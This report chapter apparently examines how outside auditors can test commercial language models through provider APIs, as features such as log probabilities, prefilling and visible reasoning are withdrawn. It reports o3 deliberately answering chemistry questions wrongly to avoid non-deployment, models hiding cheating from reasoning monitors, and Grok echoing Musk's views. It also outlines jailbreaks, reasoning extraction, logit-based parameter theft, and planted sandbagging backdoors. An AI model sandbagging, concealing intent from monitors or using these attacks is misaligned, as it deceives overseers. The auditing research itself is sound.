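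A different problem that month shows why auditors need to see more than the prompt. When asked for its opinion, Grok 4 searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject and aligned its answer with their views. xAI explained, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was xAI's product. If so, the slant came from the model's reasoning and searches, and an auditor needed to see those to find it. xAI nevertheless responded by adding a line to the prompt that told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

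### Who publishes system prompts

Few providers publish their system prompts, and those that do cover only some products. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight companies in November 2025 and found published prompts for frontier systems only at Anthropic and xAI, and none at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024 and has promised to log changes. xAI's repository covered Grok on its own website and on X, as well as text that xAI inserts before requests to its API.

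This may have changed since then. In a 2026 post about the prompts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Willison calls Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products. That conflicts with the institute's account of xAI, though he may not count xAI as a major lab or may consider its repository out of date. An auditor of Grok should check the date of the latest published prompt before relying on it.

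Even Anthropic's published system prompts are incomplete. Willison reported in 2025 that they left out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. These descriptions are also instructions, and they can affect when the model searches the web and what it does with the results. The published prompts also don't cover the many products that other businesses build on Claude.

### Checking that a published prompt is in use

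The simplest check is to ask the product for its prompt. Models often reveal it, and Trendshift's *asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks* describes a popular public collection that includes prompts for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. However, a model can omit or invent parts of its prompt.

An exchange with Grok 4 Heavy shows how little a model's answers about its own system prompt can prove. It told one user that it could not show its prompt, and agreed that the prompt forbade this. Willison first reported that the prompt was being kept secret. He later added that a display fault might have hidden the text. Another user had extracted a prompt, but Willison noted that it might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which Grok 4 Heavy could have found by searching. He concluded that outsiders could not tell whether Grok 4 Heavy was hiding its prompt.

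Comparing behaviour gives better evidence. Anthropic does not apply the prompt from its apps to its API, so an auditor can put the published prompt into an API request and compare the answers with those from the app. Suppose the app recommends one brand of painkiller in 60 of 100 answers, while the same model does so in 15 of 100 through the API with the published prompt. The gap is more than seven standard errors, so it is almost certainly not due to chance. An unpublished line in the app's prompt could cause it, but so could a tool description, a search result or a different reasoning setting.

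The auditor learns less if the two rates match than if they differ, because a match covers only the subjects tested. A hidden instruction about elections, for example, would not affect answers to questions about painkillers. The auditor can also delete one line of the published prompt at a time to see what each line does, then check whether the app behaves as if that line were there.

A prompt can also change after the audit. Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability tracking is meant to detect prompt changes as well as other changes, but it can't distinguish between them.

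For stronger evidence, the auditor needs information from the provider's or business's servers. Each response could, for example, include a hash of the system prompt, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if even one character does. The auditor could compute the hash of the published prompt and compare the two without seeing any part that the business wants to keep secret. A dishonest business could still return a false hash, so settling a dispute would require inspecting the servers.

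### What providers return of the reasoning

The largest American providers now withhold the full reasoning of their hosted models. The table summarises their current documentation, though Google's page covers Gemini 3 and 2.5 rather than the newer Gemini 4.

| Provider | What comes back without a special request | Readable summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An encrypted block, with no readable text on recent models | On request | No |
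| OpenAI | No readable reasoning; an encrypted block if OpenAI does not store the response | On request, on supported models | Only for its open-weight gpt-oss models |
| Google | An encrypted block | On request | No |
| SpaceXSI, which now provides Grok | An encrypted block from Grok 4.7 | For Grok 4.7 | No |
| DeepSeek | The full reasoning | Not needed | Yes |

The encrypted block lets the model continue from its earlier reasoning when the customer sends the conversation back, but the customer can't read it. Google's *Gemini thinking* and SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* describe much the same arrangement as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. DeepSeek is the exception, since it returns the reasoning in a separate field beside the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode*. OpenAI may require an organisation to verify its identity before it can receive reasoning summaries from the latest models.

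Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return a summary instead, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that a different model writes these summaries. Anthropic says they preserve the key ideas, but an outsider can't check this against the original. An auditor could get some idea of what summaries lose by taking full reasoning from DeepSeek or gpt-oss, having another model summarise it, and counting how often signs of misconduct disappear, though the result might not apply to Anthropic's summaries.

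Auditors can't get round this by asking the model to write its reasoning in the answer. On several Claude models, a filter may refuse such a request and return the category "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic's examples of what can trigger the filter include a scratchpad for the model to fill in before answering and a "reasoning" field in structured output. Test prompts often ask for these, so an auditor who reuses old prompts could record many refusals and wrongly attribute them to the subject of the questions. Auditors can still ask for a short explanation of the answer.

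Default settings can also hide text other than the model's reasoning about its final answer. Claude Opus 5.5 writes short notes between tool calls, but according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the text of these notes comes back empty unless the customer asks for it. An auditor who forgets this setting when testing an AI agent won't see what the model wrote about its actions as it worked.

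### Why providers encrypt it, and what that does to replays

OpenAI says in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* that it shows only summaries of its models' reasoning "for safety". Anthropic says in *Preserved thinking* that it limits access to reasoning because competitors use thousands of fake accounts to collect a model's output, especially its reasoning, and train their own models on it, a practice called distillation. The resulting models can gain dangerous capabilities without the original's safeguards. Encrypting the reasoning did not fully prevent its collection, because a customer could edit the conversation before an encrypted block and get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning.

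Anthropic's API therefore checks that nothing before the block has changed, which interferes with the replays described in the previous section. If an auditor changes a user's age from 75 to 35 in an earlier message and sends the old reasoning back, Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error. The auditor can instead have the API drop the affected reasoning, but then has to drop the same reasoning from the unedited version to keep the comparison fair. The test then shows how the model behaves without its earlier reasoning, a situation users would not normally encounter.

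For Claude Opus 5.5, the restriction applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, so two auditors can get different results from the same replay. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI also removes reasoning after an edit and reports the removal in the response.

On Claude Fable 5.2, reasoning can be reused only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. If a second auditor continues the first auditor's conversation from an unlinked account, the request goes through, but without the earlier reasoning. Anthropic restricts reuse partly for privacy, since a leaked transcript could otherwise expose private information hidden in the reasoning block. Linking the accounts of auditors who work together would solve the problem without weakening the protection against strangers.

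Auditors also can't always switch reasoning off to see what it contributes. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 reject requests to do so. Customers can set these models' effort level, but the default differs even within one family, with medium for Opus 5.5 and high for Fable 5.2. An audit that compares the two at their defaults compares different amounts of reasoning as well as different models, so it should report the effort level.

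### What full reasoning reveals, and what it leaves out

A model's full reasoning can reveal a motive that doesn't show in its answers. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model learned from a document that it might not be deployed if it did too well in chemistry. In its reasoning, o3 decided to answer six of ten questions wrongly. Someone who saw only the answers would have concluded that the model was weak at chemistry.

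Reading a model's reasoning can also make misconduct easier to detect in bulk. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to look for cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it could see only the actions.

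In the same study, when the researchers penalised the model in training for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning this in its reasoning. An auditor who relies on reasoning therefore needs to know whether the provider trained the model on the content of that reasoning, and cannot find this out by querying the model.

Even without such a penalty, a model's reasoning can omit things that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that pointed to one option. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. At the lower rate, an auditor who counted mentions would miss three quarters of the answers that hints had changed.

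An explicit plan to deceive in a model's reasoning is strong evidence of deception, but reasoning that looks innocent is only weak evidence against it. Changing an applicant's name and comparing the answers is a more reliable way to test whether the name affects a hiring decision than reading the model's explanation. The reasoning is more useful for choosing what to change.

### Refusal codes

Anthropic's API marks refusals that come from a filter with the stop code "refusal" and usually one of five categories: cybersecurity, biology, help with developing competing AI models, extraction of reasoning, or other harms. A refusal that the model writes itself is an ordinary answer, so it should carry "end_turn", the code that Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists for answers that end normally.

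Suppose a model refuses 100 of 1,000 harmless questions about biology. The main problem is an oversensitive filter if 90 of the refusals have the filter's code, but the model's own caution if only ten do. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work in biology, cybersecurity and machine learning can trigger the filters. Some refusals, however, have no category. If the filter interrupted an answer, the auditor should save the partial text with the code.

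Refusal codes show which requests the filter stopped, which partly meets Casper and colleagues' objection about studying filters separately from the model. An auditor also needs to know what the model would have answered, in case someone finds a way past the filter, and that requires an endpoint with the filter turned off.

Some monitoring isn't visible in a model's answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes systems that watch GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour and raise alerts without holding up the response. An auditor who tests only through queries can't tell how well these systems work.

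### When a second model answers

Customers can have Anthropic's API retry filtered requests on another model. For Claude Fable 5.2, the permitted substitutes are Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. The API does not retry requests that the filter declined as attempts to extract reasoning.

Retrying declined requests on another model can distort an audit. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 dangerous requests to Fable 5.2 with retries switched on. Fable answers 600 of them, six harmfully. The filter declines the other 400, and Opus 4.8 answers them, 20 harmfully. The system's rate of harmful answers is 2.6%, which is what matters to the public. Fable's own rate is 1% of the 600 requests it answered. Opus's rate is 5%, but this doesn't show that Opus is five times as dangerous as Fable, because the filter passed it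 the requests that looked worst.

The auditor can calculate these figures only if each response contains the name of the model that produced it. Anthropic's responses do, and they also record each attempt. The name at the top does not always cover the whole answer, because if the filter interrupts an answer while the API is sending it piece by piece, the second model can continue from the partial text. A marker in the response shows where the first model stopped.

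For about an hour after a retry, the API keeps a record of which model answered and may send the rest of the conversation straight to that model. Those later responses have no marker, because no filter declined them, so the auditor has to check the model's name each time. The API identifies a conversation by its opening content, so repeats of the same question might also go straight to the second model. To measure Fable alone, the auditor should leave retries off and count the refusals separately.

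An auditor who tests a model through another business's product sees the refusal code and the model's name only if the business passes them on. If the pharmacy didn't, the auditor couldn't explain its ten refusals, even though the pharmacy's own records might contain the code for each one.

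## Which features have providers withdrawn, and why?

OpenAI's first public interface, the 2020 interface for GPT-3, gave outsiders more access than its newest models do. It continued whatever text a customer sent, so prefilling needed no special setting. Customers could request top-k log probabilities, and a setting called "echo" also returned log probabilities for their own text, which made scoring possible. Since then, OpenAI and Google have removed most such features from their flagship models, and Anthropic has withdrawn its prefilling and sampling settings.

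### OpenAI

Scoring was the first feature withdrawn. In 2023, OpenAI stopped customers from combining echo with log probabilities (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). The chat interface it launched that year returned no log probabilities until December, when OpenAI added them for up to five tokens at each position. It later raised the limit to 20.

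The next restrictions came with reasoning models. OpenAI's first, o1-preview (September 2024), ran at a fixed temperature of 1 and returned no log probabilities. In its guide to GPT-6, OpenAI tells customers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probability settings unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so their users can't get log probabilities. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2, but GPT-6.2 Astra can't run without reasoning either, so its users can't get them if the rule still applies.

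An auditor can get probabilities from Luna, but only for answers it gives without reasoning, and can't get them from Astra at all. Auditors can learn little about Astra from Luna's probabilities, which may not even reflect how Luna behaves when most customers use it.

The guide mentions neither seeds nor logit bias, so their status is less clear. OpenAI's reference page marks the seed as deprecated, and a customer in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that the newer Responses interface has no seed setting. The evidence on logit bias is weaker still, because it comes from a third party's notes, *openai chat completions*, which list it among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models from o1 to GPT-5.2 reject. An auditor can check this in a few queries by using logit bias to ban the word that usually opens an answer and seeing whether it disappears.

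### Anthropic

Anthropic had less to withdraw, because its API did not offer log probabilities, seeds or logit bias. Its customers could set the temperature and prefill answers. Anthropic ended prefilling with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and restricted the sampling settings with Claude Opus 4.7 in April. A developer who had read Anthropic's migration guide reported in *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* that any temperature, top-p or top-k other than the default now caused an error.

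For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells customers to omit these settings, and the API still rejects prefilled answers. The API also restricts replays of edited conversations, as the previous section described.

Fable 5.2 also rejects forced tool calls, which auditors could use to make a model choose. An auditor would define a tool with a single field, such as a yes-or-no recommendation, and require the model to call it. Auditors can still force a choice with structured outputs, which make an answer fit a form that the customer defines.

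Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same restrictions, even though Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has verified, so an auditor who passes verification doesn't regain any of these controls.

### Google

When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warned that a temperature below 1.0 could cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical and reasoning tasks. On 21 July 2026, Google (2026) deprecated the temperature, top-p and top-k sampling settings. On Gemini 3.6 Flash, released that day, the API ignores these settings and rejects prefilled answers. Google said both changes would apply to all future models, and that future generations would return an error instead of ignoring the settings.

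Gemini 4 followed in October. Google Cloud tells customers to remove the sampling settings and any prefilled turns when they move to Gemini 4, but does not say whether the model ignores the settings or returns an error.

An ignored setting can make an audit report wrong without anyone noticing. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the model's defaults are a temperature of 1.0, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64. An auditor who sets the temperature to 0 gets a normal response with no error, and may publish results for a temperature the model never used. Auditors can check for this by sending the same open-ended question several times at temperature 0. If the answers begin differently, the API is probably ignoring the setting.

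The fixed top-p can also hide behaviour. In the earlier example about two medicines, a top-p of 0.95 would discard "Sorry", which would appear one time in 31 under the model's own probabilities. The auditor would correctly measure what Google's customers see, but could not discover how close the model was to answering differently.

Google seems to have stopped returning log probabilities with Gemini 3. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that neither model returned them through either of Google's APIs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Someone replied that this was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return them. Google Cloud's migration guide doesn't mention log probabilities for Gemini 4.

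Auditors can use older models to control sampling settings, but only temporarily. On 18 September, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them. Since 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Google has redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which ignores sampling settings.

### Old names, new models

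Google has also shortened the time in which anyone can repeat an audit. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later, on 8 October, its developer API began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and plans to start sending requests for it to Gemini 4 Carbon on 15 December, nine weeks after its release.

The old model name keeps working after a switch, so an auditor's software may keep collecting answers from the wrong model. Google announces these switches, but the auditor has to read the announcements and record the date of every query to know which model answered.

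The change may not reach every Google service at once. On 16 November, Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash among the models available for delayed requests. An auditor who can't repeat an old test on one service should therefore try the provider's others.

### What remains in December 2026

| Feature | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Google, Gemini 4 |
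|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and top-p | Unsupported | Customers must omit them; some values cause errors | Customers must remove them |
| Log probabilities | Unsupported | Not offered | Missing since Gemini 3, according to a forum reply; Gemini 4 undocumented |
| Seed | Deprecated in the older interface; absent from the newer one, according to a user | Not offered | Not on the list of settings to remove |
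| Logit bias | Undocumented; earlier reasoning models rejected it, according to third-party notes | Not offered | Not offered |
| Prefilling | Not offered in the chat interface | Rejected | Customers must remove prefilled turns |
| Forced choice through structured outputs | Available | Available | Available |
| Switching reasoning off | Not possible | Not possible | Not possible; the lowest level is "low" |

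An auditor who can download a model's weights keeps nearly all of these controls. Open-source serving programs such as vLLM offer log probabilities, scoring, seeds, logit bias and prefilling. Companies that host open-weight models offer fewer controls, and the selection varies by company. This is why so few of the OpenRouter endpoints mentioned earlier returned log probabilities, although most of the models could probably supply them.

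xAI was more generous than its American competitors for a while. Its 2025 API reference included temperature, a seed and log probabilities for up to eight tokens, but no working logit bias. SpaceXSI, which now provides Grok, may have changed this.

### How log probabilities can reveal a model's parameters

Two papers published in March 2024 give the best-documented security reason for these restrictions. Both rely on the last step of a language model's calculation.

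Before choosing a token, the model has a list of internal numbers called the hidden state, h. The number of entries in that list, d, is the model's hidden width, usually a few thousand. The final layer is a table of weights, W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary and d columns. Multiplying the two gives the logits:

z = W h

Suppose a model has a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, with this final layer:

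| Token | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 0 |
| No | 1 | 1 |
| Maybe | 0 | 1 |
| Sorry | −1 | 0 |

A hidden state of (1, 0) gives the logits (2, 1, 0, −1), the same as in the medicines example. A hidden state of (0, 1) gives (0, 1, 1, 0), and (1, 2) gives (2, 3, 2, −1). The third list is the first plus twice the second. Every list of logits this model can produce is a combination of the first two, because the hidden state contains only two numbers.

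An outsider who sees the logits, but not W or h, can work out the hidden width. The first two lists are independent and every further list is a combination of them, so the width must be 2. This amounts to stacking the lists into a matrix and finding its rank. With a real model, rounding errors mean that no list is an exact combination of the others. The outsider looks instead at the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. These drop sharply after the first d, where d is the hidden width.

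An outsider can also recover most of what the final layer contains from the same lists. Any two independent lists are mixtures of W's two columns, so the outsider knows W except for how the columns were mixed. Formally, the outsider recovers WG, where G is an unknown d-by-d matrix. Log probabilities work as well as logits because the two differ only by a constant for each list, which can be removed by subtracting one token's value from all the others.

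Carlini and colleagues recovered, in this sense, the final layers of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They also found but did not publish the hidden width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated the width at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

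The leak exposes only a small part of the model. In a model with 100 billion weights, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the final layer has about 410 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. The width also gives competitors a clue to the model's total size. Neither paper recovered the deeper layers, which perform most of the computation.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. The attack needed far more than a list of the likeliest tokens, so it used logit bias to learn about the rest of the vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggested removing logit bias, limiting the number of queries that use it, adding noise to the outputs, or forbidding customers to combine logit bias with log probabilities. The last option would still allow a slower attack that needs only logit bias and the output text, but is roughly ten times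 as expensive.

This is a good reason to restrict logit bias, or its use together with log probabilities, but a much weaker reason to withhold the top 20 log probabilities from everyone. An auditor who wants the probability of "Yes" needs only a short list of log probabilities, and the published attacks don't work on such a list without logit bias.

Closing the leak also takes away a useful test for auditors. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the set of logits a model can produce works as a fingerprint of its final layer. If a provider changes only a hidden system prompt, the logits change but remain combinations of the same basic lists. Retraining the whole model changes the lists too. An auditor could use this to tell a new prompt from a retrained model, which log probability tracking can't do. However, retraining that left the final layer untouched would look like a new prompt.

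### Copying and misuse

Providers also worry that competitors will use a model's outputs to train their own. Log probabilities make each answer more useful for this. The text "Yes" gives a competitor only the model's answer, while the log probabilities also show how likely the model was to answer "No", "Maybe" or "Sorry".

But copying doesn't require log probabilities. DeepSeek got strong reasoning from smaller models by training them on about 800,000 texts, most of them written with its R1 model. Anthropic says competitors have copied Claude too, although its API doesn't offer log probabilities. Withholding them probably makes copying more expensive without preventing it.

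Withdrawing log probabilities can also make an audit look more like an attempt to copy the model. A hiring audit that needs two queries with log probabilities may need 78,000 text answers without them. A provider that watches for accounts collecting answers on that scale could easily flag the auditor by mistake.

The evidence on misuse is stronger. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used log probabilities to see which changes to a prompt brought a model closer to answering a harmful request. Claude returned no log probabilities, so they tried prefilling. They jailbroke every Claude model they tested, using either prefilling or a prompt that had worked on another model.

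Both features can therefore help attackers as well as auditors. Good filters on the model's answers can stop some of the harm from prefilling, but the provider would be relying on them to catch everything the model no longer refuses. Removing prefilling from the public API is a reasonable precaution, but that doesn't by itself justify removing it for known auditors.

### Settings that don't suit reasoning models

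Some restrictions may have little to do with security. Google Cloud says that Gemini 3 models manage their own sampling "for optimal results". DeepSeek's advice on R1 partly supports this explanation. It told people running the model to keep the temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent endless repetition or incoherent text. DeepSeek's own API for R1 ignored the temperature setting and returned an error when users requested log probabilities. DeepSeek had already published R1's weights, so it wasn't imposing these restrictions to keep the weights secret.

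Prefilling also fits badly with reasoning, because a model that should reason before answering has no natural place to do so once the customer has begun the answer. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, customers already could not combine its reasoning mode with prefilling or a changed temperature. When reasoning was optional, customers could turn it off to get these controls back, but they can't do that on Fable 5.2.

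None of this explains why OpenAI and Google would withhold log probabilities, since reporting the probability of an answer's tokens doesn't change the answer or make the model loop. Neither OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 nor the forum reply about Gemini gives a reason. Concern about copying seems the most likely explanation, perhaps along with the cost of supporting a feature that few customers use.

| Restriction | Reason the provider gives | Other likely reasons |
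|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature and top-p | Google: the model manages its own sampling, and low temperatures can cause loops | Fewer settings to support |
| No log probabilities from reasoning models | None in OpenAI's guide | Copying; attacks on safeguards |
| No prefilling | None in Google's or Anthropic's migration guides | Conflict with reasoning; attacks on safeguards |
| Errors when customers edit turns before saved reasoning | Anthropic: copying and privacy | None needed |
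| No seed | None in OpenAI's reference page | It never repeated outputs reliably |

Google's suggested replacements are for businesses that want consistent output. Google recommends a system instruction with explicit rules, and its *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* also suggests choosing a reasoning level and a fixed answer format. An auditor can't substitute these for temperature, because they change the behaviour under test and the output is still sampled at random.

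### Which restrictions hurt auditors most

An auditor who lacks one feature can often use another. The main problem with the flagship models is that providers have withdrawn several features, including the substitutes.

An auditor can check whether a model has changed by tracking its log probabilities or, if the provider allows a temperature near 0, by using B3IT. If the provider offers neither feature, the auditor has to rely on less sensitive methods such as Model Equality Testing.

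Compulsory reasoning makes that test more expensive. A sample of 250 answers of 50 tokens each costs $0.50 at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens. If the model first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each answer, the same sample costs $10.50. The auditor can't avoid this by limiting the length of the response, because Anthropic counts reasoning towards the limit, and the model may stop before starting the answer.

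The loss of log probabilities is probably the most serious for auditors without a contract, because log probabilities help them check which model is answering, and every other finding depends on knowing that. They help little with other tests when a model's reasoning has already determined its answer.

The loss of prefilling affects fewer audits, but prefilling has no good substitute. In the earlier example, doing without it raised the cost of one estimate from 45 cents to $7,500. Restrictions on edited conversations similarly hinder auditors who want to change one fact in a conversation and replay the rest.

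A fixed temperature is less of a problem when auditors want to measure what users experience, because users get the same fixed temperature. Losing the seed matters least, since auditors can repeat a test with a fresh sample and compare the rates.

### Terms of service and the fear of a ban

A feature is of little use to auditors if using it could cost them their accounts. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from trying to discover the underlying components of its models, bypassing its safety measures, or using outputs to develop competing models. Read literally, the first rule could prohibit Finlayson and colleagues' fingerprint, and the second could prohibit any serious test of a model's safeguards.

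Such rules have affected researchers. In September 2024, Benj Edwards reported in Ars Technica's *Ban warnings fly as users dare to probe the "thoughts" of OpenAI's latest model* that OpenAI had emailed warnings to people who asked o1 about its reasoning. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, said the warning hindered safety research on the model.

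A ban can destroy evidence as well as stop new tests. Because Fable 5.2 ties saved reasoning to an account, an auditor who loses the account may be unable to continue recorded conversations with their reasoning intact. Google's enforcement actions can affect an entire cloud project. In its release notes, Google recommends that businesses with many users send an anonymous identifier for each, so that one person's violation is less likely to shut out everyone. A university whose researchers share a project could send an identifier for each researcher.

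Providers may also see auditors' questions. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5.2 to let it keep their data for 30 days, and since 26 October Google has stored requests from new paid projects by default, though customers can opt out. These records can help a provider investigate misuse, but they could also help it identify an auditor or recognise a secret test.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that providers' terms and enforcement discourage good-faith research, and that companies' own access programmes are an inadequate substitute because the companies choose who takes part. They propose two commitments for providers to make as a remedy.

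A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who test a model in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Software companies have long made similar promises to people who look for security flaws. A technical safe harbour protects researchers' accounts from suspension. A provider could let universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a fair and prompt appeal.

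Providers can reasonably object that anyone caught attacking a model could claim to be a researcher. For the technical safe harbour, approving researchers in advance largely answers this objection, though it may exclude journalists and independent testers who have no institution behind them. For the legal safe harbour, Longpre and colleagues would judge researchers by their conduct instead of their credentials. Someone who reports a flaw and avoids harming anyone would qualify, while someone who publishes private data wouldn't.

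The proposal would make existing access safer to use, but it wouldn't restore access to log probabilities. A provider's promise also covers only that provider. An auditor who tests a pharmacy's chatbot may still face a legal claim from the pharmacy or lose their account there, even if the model's provider has promised not to act against researchers.

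## Where do queries stop being enough?

Restoring every feature that providers have withdrawn would make many audits cheaper, but it would not reveal flaws that appear only on inputs nobody thinks to send. It would only partly help auditors assess a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test. Some audit questions are also about the provider rather than the model's answers. For example, whether a provider would notice its own AI agents misbehaving depends on its staff, software and records.

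### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor with only black-box access can prove that a model fails but can't prove that it never does, because nobody can try every input. The rule of three doesn't solve this, because it bounds the failure rate only for questions from the same source as the test questions and doesn't cover kinds of input that the auditor never sent.

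The clearest example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. If the trigger is one particular pair of tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary, there are about 16 billion pairs to try. Log probabilities don't shorten the search if they look normal whenever the trigger is absent. An auditor with deeper access can also examine gradients, and Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list gradient patterns as one way to detect a backdoor. Even then, finding nothing doesn't prove that there is no backdoor.

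Better query features would largely meet some of the other objections. Casper and colleagues warn that black-box tests can mislead people about when models acquire an ability. Suppose a task requires getting all ten tokens of an answer right. If successive models have a 50%, 70% and 90% chance of getting each token right, they give the full answer 0.1%, 3% and 35% of the time. Someone who counts correct answers would see almost no ability and then a sudden jump, while an auditor who can see the probability the model gives each correct token would see steady progress.

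Casper and colleagues also consider many black-box attacks to be inefficient versions of white-box ones. Access to log probabilities narrows the gap in efficiency, as Andriushchenko and colleagues' jailbreaks showed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are still competitive, and that some of the most effective attacks are prompts people wrote by hand. White-box attacks find different weaknesses, often using strings of apparent gibberish that no person would think to try. An auditor without the weights can use some of these strings, since ones developed on open-weight models have also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

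Queries can only partly explain a model's decision. The model's own account of it is unreliable. Replaying the conversation with one fact changed can establish what caused the decision, but it can't locate the fault inside the model, so it does little to help the developer fix it.

White-box access should also help auditors show that a flaw is absent, though this is difficult. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If a classifier could not tell from the model's internal activity whether a user had said they were liberal or conservative, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to the user's politics. But a capable model that has just read "I am a conservative" will almost certainly represent that internally. The classifier would then succeed, and the auditor would still not know whether the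 model uses the information to flatter.

### Searching for a planted flaw

Researchers can test these arguments with an auditing game, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another looks for it without knowing what the first team did. In 2025, Anthropic ran a game using a model with a hidden objective. It inspired a later game on sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes this second game, run by researchers mostly from the UK AI Security Institute. Unlike the Anthropic game, it included innocent models that the planting team had designed to look suspicious. Without such decoys, a game can't measure how often auditors would accuse an innocent provider.

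The planting team built five models for the final game. Two were sandbaggers:

- Cedar was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one unless its input began with a password. Asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it gave the correct answer, 11, with the password and 8 without it. The mistake looked like an honest slip by a weaker model.
- Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges that required tools. Its "password" was a list of tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

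The other three were decoys. Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning, and Baobab overused double negatives. Yew was a copy of the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger.

| Stage | What the searching team could do | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial game with five simpler models | Read transcripts and try prompts | 40 person-hours | Mostly successful, but missed one of two sandbaggers |
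| Final game, phase one | Also use deception probes | 160 person-hours | Classified one of five models correctly |
| Final game, phase two | Also train the models on up to 16 correct answers | 80 more person-hours | Classified two of five correctly |

In phase one, the searching team put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three decoys and named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy.

Log probabilities would probably not have helped the auditors. The planting team had trained Cedar to match the small model's whole probability distribution at each token, so its probabilities would also have looked like a weak model's. A close match between a large model and a much smaller one might have raised suspicion, but Yew, which was not sandbagging, would have matched the small model at least as well. More sampling would only have given a more precise estimate of how well Cedar performed while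 sandbagging.

Further training worked better, and training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore both sandbaggers' full performance. During the game, this raised the searching team's estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges, but it worked there afterwards. The method also improved some of the models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score after training does not prove sandbagging. This matters less to an auditor who only wants to know what a model can do, because the higher score is the relevant one. The auditor also doesn't need to see the weights if the provider runs the training, as OpenAI has done for GPT-3.5 customers.

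The game gives weaker support for inspecting a model's internal activity. Deception probes are classifiers that look for signs of deception in that activity. They correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but double negatives also triggered them, and the searching team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The rules also favoured probes, since they let the planting team train its models to defeat black-box tests but not white-box detectors.

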